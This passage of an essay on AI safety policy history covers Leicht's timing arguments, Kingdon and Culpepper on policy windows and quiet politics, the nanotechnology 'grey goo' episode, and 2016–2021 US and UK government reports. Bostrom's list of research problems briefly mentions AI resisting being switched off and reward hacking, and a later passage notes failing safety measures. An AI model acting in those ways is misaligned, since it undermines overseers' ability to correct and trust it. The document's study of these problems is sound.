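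Whatever damage the bankruptcy did, the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement within seven months of it, and Britain hosted the Bletchley summit within a year. A defender of restraint can say that the community had built up enough trust to withstand the damage. But Hinton and Bengio had reputations independent of effective altruism, and the community may have relied on their credibility in 2023 rather than its own. ChatGPT had also just created an urgent demand for people who could explain AI to ministers.

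The scandal also did its damage through money and personal association, which avoiding publicity did not protect against. If anything, the scandal weakens the case for restraint, because a field that could lose a major donor to a fraud scandal and still help bring about an international summit a year later could probably have survived a clumsy campaign in 2018.

But the comparison is imperfect, because a donor's fraud isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A minister could dismiss Bankman-Fried and still listen to the argument, whereas a campaign that wrongly predicted disaster would discredit the argument itself.

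### Too successful too soon

In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, one member of the community warned that this might happen. The recent outreach had worked very well, and the public had got the impression that AI that could threaten humanity was close. The writer thought it was probably more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty.

In one imagined scenario set in 2028, AI has brought many benefits and some ordinary harms, humanity has not gone extinct, and "that whole 2023 furore is starting to look a bit silly". Ministers who spoke up are embarrassed, and AI fairness researchers seem to have been right all along. But the most dangerous period is just beginning, and leaders who were embarrassed once are harder to persuade again.

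The author did not think the campaign had been wrong and accepted that such early support might prove necessary. The note recommended telling audiences plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come, cooperating with AI ethics researchers on shared aims such as outside testing and legal liability, and planning for when politicians regretted having spoken.

Some readers replied that AI would keep improving in visible ways, so nobody would look back on 2023 and laugh. The author called this "plausible-to-likely" and a strong counterargument. Another reader was less hopeful, expecting people to see useful products that seemed harmless and conclude that the doomsayers had nearly robbed them of something wonderful.

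So far the evidence favors the optimists. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe leaders of several major AI companies themselves calling for slower development. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering", so the accusation persists, but the warnings of 2023 do not look silly three and a half years after the note.

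### Leicht's argument that 2023 was too early

Anton Leicht argued in Tech Policy Press that by December 2024 safety advocates had already lost some credibility by focusing on risks that nobody could yet see, and had little to show for it. He doubted that two years of work had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely to pass by, say, 2028.

Leicht argues that advocates had to describe frightening future systems because they wanted strict rules on training AI, which need a vivid justification. They usually hedged carefully, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. His main example is the fear that AI would help people create dangerous pathogens. It made AI risk concrete, but it left some policymakers with an exaggerated sense of urgency. When later evidence suggested that the models of the day posed only a limited biological risk, the advocates who had stressed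 the danger lost credibility.

Such laws also gained opponents faster than supporters because of their timing. Companies notice the paperwork at once, while voters see no benefit when a law prevents a disaster that might have happened years later.

Alliances also caused problems for safety advocates. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, to cover general-purpose models. To save the act at the last minute, they had to side with a broad coalition whose other demands annoyed industry and right-wing parties. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. When advocates backed testing requirements that suited the leading AI companies, civil society groups accused them of helping those companies write their own rules.

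Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on institutions. Bodies such as the British and American AI safety institutes could hire experts, earn respect across party lines and give trusted advice once the risks became clearer. Far fewer companies and interest groups fight the creation of a research body than fight a law that restricts them. He noted that Britain's new Labour government had mostly kept the safety commitments of its Conservative predecessor.

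It isn't clear, though, that the institutes would have been created without the public warnings about AI. Britain launched its institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit and some months after the pause letter and the extinction statement made the news. With less publicity that spring, the prime minister might have been less interested. The American institute was also less secure than the British one. It was tied to President Biden's executive order on AI, and in February 2025 Leicht himself remarked on how little Democrats were doing to defend the institute or the order after Donald Trump returned to office.

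Leicht's verdict depends on how many chances advocates expected to get. He thought they should, if anything, have pushed harder if they believed 2023 was the only one, but saved their effort for later if they expected more. He said his whole argument holds only if the risks from AI grow fairly smoothly, with no sudden jump that would rule out serious warning signs. He accepted that some serious scholars expect such a jump, and that his argument is less persuasive for them.

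### What Leicht has written since

Two months later Leicht described the problem with waiting more clearly than most of his critics had. He argued that floods help environmental campaigners and the Three Mile Island accident turned Americans against nuclear power, but AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, he did not find waiting for a wake-up call a very compelling strategy.

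Leicht has nevertheless remained wary of early and loud demands. In July 2025, his *A Moving Target* discussed why governments might not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively. It opened with the fall of Singapore in 1942, when the British had prepared heavy guns for an attack from the sea and the Japanese came overland from the north. That September he urged funders not to build a mass movement for AI safety, partly because its worst moments would discredit the field's experts. A March 2026 essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, was subtitled "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics".

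A month later, though, Leicht conceded in *Seductive Salience* a point that favors people who regret the lack of preparation. Before an issue attracts attention, he writes, it takes few resources to develop policies that politicians might later want and to circulate them among the right people. He was writing about jobs and AI in 2026, but the same reasoning applies to safety in 2018. If the community had ideas worth preparing then, this suggests it could have prepared them with few resources and without a public campaign.

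His forecast that opponents of regulation would be more effective the next time has had a mixed record. In 2025 they launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. But by October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund had raised nothing in the previous quarter, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections.

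His condition about smooth progress is in more doubt. In September 2026 Leicht and Singer wrote that AI models were helping researchers develop better models faster and faster, and that some people saw the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Safety measures kept failing and internal incidents were becoming more numerous. So the warning signs Leicht had hoped for arrived before any catastrophe, and they persuaded many people inside the companies. But by then AI development was moving beyond government oversight, and he thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

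## Whether low public attention helps advocates or industry

Decades of political science research, mostly on subjects far from AI, only partly supports the idea that policies are easier to win when few people are watching. People who regret the AI safety community's quiet years usually assume this, reasoning that officials have time to meet, nobody has picked a side, and lobbyists haven't arrived.

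### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can still steer a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

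Both halves of the dilemma applied to AI between 2015 and 2022. Rules would have been relatively easy to introduce, because only a few companies were training very large models and hardly anyone depended on them yet. But, as Flynn and Muehlhauser reported, people in the field didn't know which rules to ask for, so advocates might have won the wrong law as easily as the right one.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and choosing paths that people can later correct, rather than waiting. They add that experience with similar technologies may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes. For AI in 2018, this advice would have favoured modest measures that made sense on most views of the risk, such as a duty to report accidents or a regulator with the power to question companies.

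He also distrusted dependence on a few very large, expensive installations, and AI was moving toward that kind of dependence. His advice is harder to apply to AI because huge data centres, though difficult to abandon, are easy for an inspector to find.

### Kingdon on preparing early

John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, which he based on the American federal government, explains why a good proposal can sit unused for years. Specialists propose an idea, listen to the criticism, revise it and propose it again, a process Kingdon called "softening up". This can take decades, while politicians' attention shifts between subjects within months. Once a window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch" (quoted in Cairney 2018, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*).

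On this theory, a draft bill on advanced AI would have achieved almost nothing in 2018. In 2023 it might have been valuable, but it might also have been useless, since Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most policy windows close before anyone uses them.

How long the preparation lasts therefore matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a window has a 10% chance of opening each year. The chance that at least one opens is 27% over the three years a draft might stay usable, and 65% over the ten years a working relationship with legislators' staff might last. On this theory, contacts and general legal tools are therefore better preparation than detailed limits.

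Softening up doesn't require a public campaign either. Kingdon's book, extracted on the University of Utah page *Garbage Can*, describes specialists trying out their ideas by going to lunch, circulating papers and testifying at hearings. FHI and the think tanks were already engaging quietly in much the same way, though with very few people and hardly any bills.

Cairney writes that governments often copy a proposal that another country has already worked out, and that a determined advocate has more influence in a small political system than in Washington. Someone planning in 2017 might therefore reasonably have started with a city, an American state or a smaller country. Cairney also complains that many scholars use Kingdon's metaphor loosely, and windows are easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

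### Culpepper on quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* most directly challenges the idea of an easy, unopposed period. Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers of large companies got the ones they wanted, often against substantial political opposition. He summed up the book in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

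Managers win contests that draw little public attention because they know more than the other participants. Legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, and governments appoint them to the committees that write the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of Culpepper's book, describes a Dutch committee that drew up a voluntary code of corporate governance in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, and trade unions had no seat. Companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it suited the managers because they kept their defences against takeovers.

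If AI followed the same pattern, the companies should have done best between 2015 and 2022, when they employed most of the people who understood the technology and few voters cared what rules applied to it. Sludge (2026) reports that AI lobbying in Washington was fairly steady from 2020 to 2022, before it surged. The lower level of lobbying before the surge doesn't show that opposition was weak, because companies had little reason to fight when nobody was proposing anything that would cost them much.

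Europe's privacy law shows how quickly public attention can weaken industry's influence over a bill. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper recalled that Google had more lobbyists on the draft General Data Protection Regulation than the European Commission had staff, and that they were successfully "amending the bill to death". Then, in June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. Europeans were furious, and the bill, which was already before the European Parliament, became the toughest privacy law in the world. The Obama administration took much longer to produce a bill. By then it was trying to repair relations with the companies, which helped weaken the proposal before it reached Congress, where it failed.

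The comparison supports Kingdon's argument, since the Europeans had a draft ready. It also counts against the view that the draft could have passed intact with little public attention.

However, quiet politics doesn't always favour business. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) accepts evidence that powerful Danish trade unions also do well out of the public eye. Success depends on whether a group has access to officials and expertise they respect. The AI safety community had a little of both, especially in Britain, so it could hope to win measures the companies didn't mind.

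Public attention could help advocates by increasing support for regulation. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) tested this in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, using a survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They first recorded people's views, and later had some of them read real news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the readers became more supportive of regulating technology and thought the issue more important. Anger explained part of the change. The experiment measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether more attention would have led to regulation.

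American Affairs reports on a much larger study of actual political fights, in which Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. He found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side. Some of this reflects the choice of issues, because business tends to unite on subjects that voters already care about.

Evidence from AI suggests that industry can also hold or gain power when public attention is high. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT further concentrated power in large technology companies, even as it made AI a public issue. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found 27 patterns of corporate influence in news coverage of major AI events, when attention was presumably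 high. Public attention gives advocates a chance against business, but companies still have the advantage in money and engineers.

Attention also helps less once an issue has become partisan. In the interview with Grossmann, Culpepper said that news that Exxon's scientists had privately predicted global warming increased support for climate regulation among readers in Britain, France and Germany. It did the same among American Democrats but hardly changed Republicans' views. AI was not a partisan issue before 2022, which is an argument for starting early, provided that an early campaign would not have made it partisan.

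### Nanotechnology and the grey goo scare

In the case of nanotechnology, somebody did warn the public early. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines the size of molecules. These "assemblers" would arrange atoms in almost any way and copy themselves. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) retells one of Drexler's examples, in which a vat of assemblers grows a rocket engine in less than a day. Drexler also warned that self-copying machines might run out of control, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He urged society to prepare because he thought the technology was inevitable.

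Governments had little reason to act on the warning for the next decade. Drexler wrote a dense technical textbook in 1992, and his Foresight Institute held conferences. One in November 1998 drew about 300 people and had a Nobel laureate as keynote speaker. Yet MIT Technology Review (1999) was already asking whether mainstream science would leave him behind.

Other scientists had started to use the word "nanotechnology" for much less ambitious work, mainly on very fine particles for products such as sunscreen and stain-resistant cloth. Keiper thinks they attacked Drexler partly because they feared that his talk of wonders and disasters would make their own research look fanciful or dangerous. In 1999 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote to a congressional subcommittee that Drexler's version "will always remain a fantasy". Drexler's allies answered that living cells already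 contain molecular machines. Keiper found no conclusive proof that Drexler was wrong, but nobody knew how to build an assembler.

Public attention finally came in the early 2000s, but it did little to help Drexler. The computer scientist Bill Joy published a frightening article around the time the American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative. Michael Crichton wrote a bestselling thriller about nanotechnology, Prince Charles expressed concern, and some critics demanded a moratorium on research. By then governments and businesses were investing billions. Researchers began several studies of nanotechnology's effects on health and safety, but the American government dropped a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis called for that study to be reinstated to settle the argument.

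Drexler spent the following years trying to distance himself from his own warning. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the scare had "hampered rational public debate" and distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between countries. A year later, in *Engines of Distortion* (Drexler, 2005), he wrote that a report by Britain's Royal Society had misstated his views twice, citing publications in which he had said the opposite. He later worked on AI at FHI.

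Muehlhauser examined this history for Open Philanthropy in the 2017 report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, choosing cases partly for their resemblance to the young field of AI risk. He thought it plausible that Drexler's supporters had stunted their field by courting the public before doing much technical work and by disparaging chemists in neighbouring fields. Flynn advised against proposing AI policies the same year, so people who favoured restraint had a recent example of how publicity might harm a field.

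Nanotechnology isn't a very secure example. Muehlhauser warned that he had looked at it quickly and was more likely to be mistaken about it than about his main case. Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Slow Acceptance of Molecular Manufacturing* (2006) reproduces a supporter's list of other possible causes, including the catchy phrase "grey goo" and Drexler's support for cryonics, which is freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Or the field may have stalled simply because assemblers are extremely hard to make.

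### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody built a self-copying assembler, so Drexler's critics were never confronted with evidence that they were wrong. But AI laboratories kept producing more capable systems, and after November 2022 the public could try them in a browser. So a warning about AI that sounded premature in 2016 had a good chance of seeming more reasonable later.

The warnings about AI also had much more support from leading researchers than Drexler's did. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2015 letter, whereas Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was a Nobel laureate. Restraint may partly explain this difference, since the letter's demands were modest.

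AI is also the harder case because several AI companies were trying to build what worried the safety community, so any serious limit would have threatened their main product. Companies selling sunscreen had no plans to build assemblers. They disliked the subject even though a ban on self-copying machines would have cost them almost nothing.

### What advocates could have won quietly

Advocates had the best chance with measures that needed expertise, cost companies little and didn't depend on voters. Examples include a technical definition in a draft law, such as the European Union's provisions on general-purpose AI, and a standard for testing models. Even for these, advocates would have needed people willing to sit through years of committee meetings, because companies could send plenty of their own. A voluntary standard might also have ended as the Dutch code did.

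Staffing was a better bet. A ministry could hire a few people who understood machine learning without provoking anybody.

Companies, however, would have had strong reasons to resist licences for training large models, strict liability for accidents or an enforced pause. Officials would have turned to those same companies for advice, and hardly any voters would have noticed the result. Advocates could have drafted such laws in 2018, but they probably wouldn't have had much chance of getting them passed before something like ChatGPT appeared.

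## How press and governments received warnings before 2022

Officials in Washington and London considered the dangers of superintelligence years before ChatGPT, and several put their conclusions in writing. Most judged the danger too distant to shape policy, but officials in Washington endorsed more research, which was the main thing safety groups asked for in 2016.

### Hawking, Musk and the press

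The most widely heard warnings came from two celebrities. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". That December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers around the world reported both remarks.

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His joke left open the possibility that the problem might arise one day, but it made anyone already working on it look foolish. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to alarmists who predicted an AI apocalypse,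 with Hawking and Musk as its main examples. Both men had signed the mild 2015 open letter on AI research, so making modest demands evidently did little to protect people who used alarming language.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, complained to the White House in 2016 about commentary by "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". That description fit Stephen Hawking, a physicist, but some AI researchers were also worried, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard textbook.

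The press also covered reassuring findings about AI. When a Stanford panel found no imminent threat in September 2016, GeekWire contrasted its finding with the fears of Hawking and Musk. Another outlet used the headline *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times told a parliamentary inquiry that an article with robots or AI in the headline was sure to get twice as many clicks, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018).

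Even so, frightening stories did not dominate the coverage. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined thirty years of New York Times articles and found them consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, although worries about losing control of it had grown in the years before the study. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and that nearly 12% mentioned Musk. Neither study measured how seriously reporters took the idea of extinction, but a typical reader in those years evidently saw far more about new products than about that risk.

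In July 2017, Musk took his warning to a meeting of American state governors. He called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization and urged them to regulate it before a disaster happened. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would propose rules before knowing exactly what they were dealing with. Musk answered by suggesting a regulatory agency whose first task would be to learn about the technology. His proposal was more specific than anything in the open letters, but it came from one businessman in a question-and-answer session, and he had no draft bill to give them.

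### What people told the White House

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced a series of public workshops on AI. The early ones mostly dealt with present-day problems. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, opened the first workshop by arguing that there was ample time to worry about AGI later and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. But the office also devoted a workshop, held in Pittsburgh in June, to the safety and control of AI.

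The office then invited public comments. That September, Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge, released 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces extracts from those that discussed safety or the long term. Because MIRI chose the extracts by subject, they show what the interested parties wanted but not how common such concerns were among the 161 responses.

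| Respondent | On advanced AI | Main request or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, FHI | Raises long-term concerns | Research on four technical problems |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Systems might pursue the wrong goals all too well | Technical research, and incentives for developers to cooperate |
| Anthony Aguirre, FLI | Future systems may exceed human understanding | More money for safety research |
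| Ian Goodfellow, OpenAI | Systems will need to share their users' values in the very long term | Public funding to start on this early |
| Stephen Smith, AAAI | Most AI researchers doubt the prospect of superintelligence | A funded discipline of AI safety engineering |
| Tim Day, US Chamber of Commerce | Fears of rogue AI misunderstand the technology | Scrutiny of how people misuse AI |
| Ryan Hagemann, Niskanen Center, a think tank | A runaway AI is entirely speculative | No alarming language from officials |
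| Manuel Beltran, Boeing | AGI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" | Long-term work on the ethics of AGI |

Bostrom called his four topics "shovel ready", meaning that researchers could start on them at once:

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a system well behaved when people can check its work only occasionally.
- **Interruptibility:** making sure it has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.
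- **Reward hacking:** preventing it from finding destructive shortcuts to the goal it was given.
- **Value learning:** working out what users want when they don't state it and aren't always rational.

These were good topics, and researchers still work on all of them, but a government could fund every one without requiring anything of companies.

Soares went further and advised the White House "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts were highly uncertain about the future of AI and because AI research could save lives in the near term. The community's oldest organization was therefore arguing against broad regulation in 2016, when some critics wish the community had demanded more.

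Hagemann found similar material on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Arguing against alarm, he quoted its statement that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". FLI probably chose those words to reassure AI researchers, but they were equally useful for arguing against government intervention.

The sceptical AAAI, the field's main professional society, made the suggestion closest to a legal limit. Smith pointed to high-speed financial trading, where machines act faster than people can supervise them, and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. His concern was what existing systems could do, but someone worried about superintelligence could have supported the same limits, with the AAAI as an ally.

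### *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*

On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the clearest statement before ChatGPT of what the American government thought of these warnings. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The subcommittee that drafted it included members from the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Council.

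The drafters accurately described the danger that if AI rapidly improved itself in an "intelligence explosion", humans might lose control of their destiny or even become extinct. They noted that science fiction had long explored this scenario and that some influential industry leaders had recently raised it. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

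"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 White House report, argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It recommended investing in research on more capable systems and dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing ones, which would build the capacity to handle larger problems.

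This holds for basic research and for hiring officials who understand machine learning, but not for every policy. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously might require companies to report their most ambitious projects, or prepare legal powers to stop one, while one that thought the fears groundless would have little reason to do either. But to answer the White House, somebody had to name such a policy and defend it. The following year, Flynn was still advising the community not to propose any, with few exceptions. So the officials and the people warning them largely agreed about what to do in 2016, even though they disagreed about the danger.

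In a covering letter, two of the president's senior advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Yet the report also cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years later. If that 50% is spread evenly over the 24 years, the chance within the first 20 is about 42%, which is too high to call very unlikely.

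The drafters had some reason to discount the survey. Bostrom was one of its two authors, and experts had been wrong about AI many times. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. According to a review that the report cites, most of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 put general AI about 20 years away. Another review found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, though that applies equally to the advisers' own 20-year forecast.

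The council did propose a way to notice if the forecast was going wrong. Drawing on what researchers had said at the workshops, it described three kinds of milestone that might show general AI was approaching:

1. A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, as a robot would if it could do all of a household's cleaning as well as a person.
2. One method replaces several that researchers had used for different purposes.
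3. Researchers solve a specific hard problem, such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government monitor other countries, and that companies tell the government if a milestone was likely to arrive soon. The last recommendation would have been valuable if it had been binding, but the council wrote only that industry "should" do it. The council also didn't say what officials should do in response to any milestone, so they had no guidance from its plan in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, write poems and answer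 questions, came fairly close to the third milestone.

The drafters were more forceful on safety than their famous sentence suggests. They wrote that developers who could not be confident that a system was safe and controllable "cannot and should not" deploy it. They quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper published that summer. Its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the workshop on safety and control and later co-founded Anthropic. The drafters recommended more long-term research and "a mature field of AI safety engineering". They foresaw that competition might make AI laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor. But they proposed no law to address these concerns. The president's chief economist had told one workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it, and Engadget's *The White House reveals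 proposals to research and fund AI* reported that the drafters saw no need for broad regulation of AI research or practice.

MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable, which was consistent with MIRI's earlier requests for research and advice against regulation. A few years earlier, it would have been hard to imagine a White House report discussing an intelligence explosion at all. But MIRI's praise meant that the government heard no complaint from the people most worried about the subject.

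One complaint came from outside the main safety groups. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the report's comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile phones and said the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. Bill Hibbard, who had argued for democratic control of AI since 2002, wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He expected critics to object that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI and that companies and armies would lose their competitive advantage. To address the first objection, he proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems much as they already searched for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

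Hibbard's proposal was concrete but badly timed. He published it on 27 November, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, so most of the officials he was criticizing had less than two months left in their jobs.

### Obama and the Stanford panel

That autumn, President Obama guest-edited an issue of Wired and discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT News. The interview appeared online the same day as the council's report.

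Obama had heard Musk's concerns directly. According to MIRI's account of an interview with him, he thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw "some prudence" in watching for benchmarks that would show it was coming. If it was three or five decades away, he expected later generations to be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

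His answer was close to the council's and has the same weakness. Monitoring for danger helps only if the danger approaches slowly and somebody has already decided what to do when it appears. Still, the president was talking about benchmarks for general intelligence, so he had not dismissed the topic, and an adviser with a good list of benchmarks and responses might have interested him.

The experts whom officials trusted were more dismissive. In September 2016 a panel of 17 specialists at Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel examined how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, from transport to health care, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably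 not even possible.

The panel also warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it might slow the technology down or drive it underground, which would hamper work on making it safe. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who had chaired the project's standing committee and the panel respectively, repeated the panel's view that poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation would be "a tragic mistake". They added that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

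The panel was confident because each AI application then took years of specialized research, so success at driving a car was no guide to success at folding laundry. That was a fair description of the systems of 2016, but general-purpose language models have since made it obsolete. The panel underestimated general systems, but it was also too optimistic in expecting self-driving cars to be commonplace soon. These errors suggest that even leading researchers found it hard to tell which problems would be solved first.

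Some experts mildly disagreed in public at the time. In an article republished on the website gotcha!, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI, said some AI researchers thought the panel too pessimistic about superhuman machines. Russell questioned whether the panel's outlook was too optimistic, but agreed there was no imminent threat. A busy official who read both men's comments could reasonably have concluded that the matter could wait.

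The council's report and the Stanford report were not independent judgements. Etzioni, who opened the White House workshops, was on the Stanford panel, and the council cited the panel's work. Grosz and Stone were pleased that this work had helped shape the government's thinking. A small circle of respected researchers was advising everyone, and those researchers were a bigger obstacle to campaigners than the Chamber of Commerce was.

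### Britain from 2018 to 2021

British parliamentarians reached much the same conclusion as Obama's officials but put it more bluntly. In June 2017 the House of Lords set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. The committee reported in April 2018 that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks and opportunities to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The risks it had in mind included prejudice built into automated decisions, the power of companies that hold vast amounts of data, and lost jobs. It thought AI-specific regulation was inappropriate at that stage and proposed five ethical principles instead.

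The committee also said there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing written evidence from one professor, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Several other witnesses complained that Hollywood and careless journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of AI, and that talk of superintelligence distracted people from immediate problems. Some feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Others blamed AI researchers for exaggerating what their systems could do in order to win grants.

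The Entrepreneurs Network's blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published just after the report, objected to the committee's dismissal of superintelligence and cited the late Stephen Hawking in reply.

The committee did read the safety community's work, however. Its report describes how AI could mass-produce personalized phishing emails, citing a study of malicious uses of AI to which FHI and CSER had contributed. It also relies on Muehlhauser's research for its account of failed predictions in the early years of AI. The peers used this work on crime and history but set aside the danger that had brought most of those researchers into the field. They also recommended that Britain convene a global summit on norms for AI, more than five years before Bletchley. In October 2016 a House of Commons committee had asked for a standing commission on AI, though it thought it was too early for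 specific rules.

In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, ministers stated in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. "Non-aligned" means that the system's goals don't match those of the people it is supposed to serve.

The strategy promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, including a check on whether the civil service had enough technical expertise. It also committed the government to working with its security and defence bodies and with leading researchers "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks", and to monitoring AI progress more closely and promptly.

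These commitments were a small part of a long strategy about growth, skills and investment, in which the government also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The passage on long-term risk did not restrict what companies could build. But officials had now publicly accepted that the risk deserved their attention and had asked researchers to help them understand it. A House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning also took evidence on technological risks from a researcher at CSER.

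The Lords committee and the government were separate bodies with different members and purposes, so the change from 2018 to 2021 does not show that either changed its mind. The warnings have since become more explicit. In a January 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026), a peer asked the government to protect humanity from superintelligence and named extinction as one of the risks.

### How open the doors were

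Someone who defends restraint can read these documents as polite refusals. The White House, the Stanford panel and the Lords committee all considered superintelligence and put it aside, on the similar grounds that the technology was far away and most experts thought the fears exaggerated. An advocate who proposed licensing the training of large models in 2017 would have met officials who had just read that AGI was decades off, and professional societies ready to confirm it.

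The other reading is that officials were partly receptive and nobody made a concrete request. Officials held a workshop on controlling AI, described the danger fairly, and endorsed more safety research. These steps were easy to agree to, since no company objected to the government paying for research. But safety groups had hardly asked for anything harder, so their experience can't show that officials would have refused it.

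Musk asked for a regulator and Hibbard for a legal right to information, and neither request succeeded. But neither man had an organization working on the proposal, legislators to introduce it, or other experts to vouch for it, so their failures are poor evidence of what a well-prepared request would have achieved.

The most promising request in 2016 would probably have been to make the council's advice to industry mandatory. Companies would have told the government when they were training unusually capable systems or expected to reach one of the milestones, and officials would have decided in advance how to respond to each milestone. This fits the council's argument, because knowing what companies are building is useful whether or not superintelligence is near. It also fits the AAAI's interest in safety engineering. Companies would have disliked sharing secrets, but the burden would have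 been far lighter than that of a licence or a pause.

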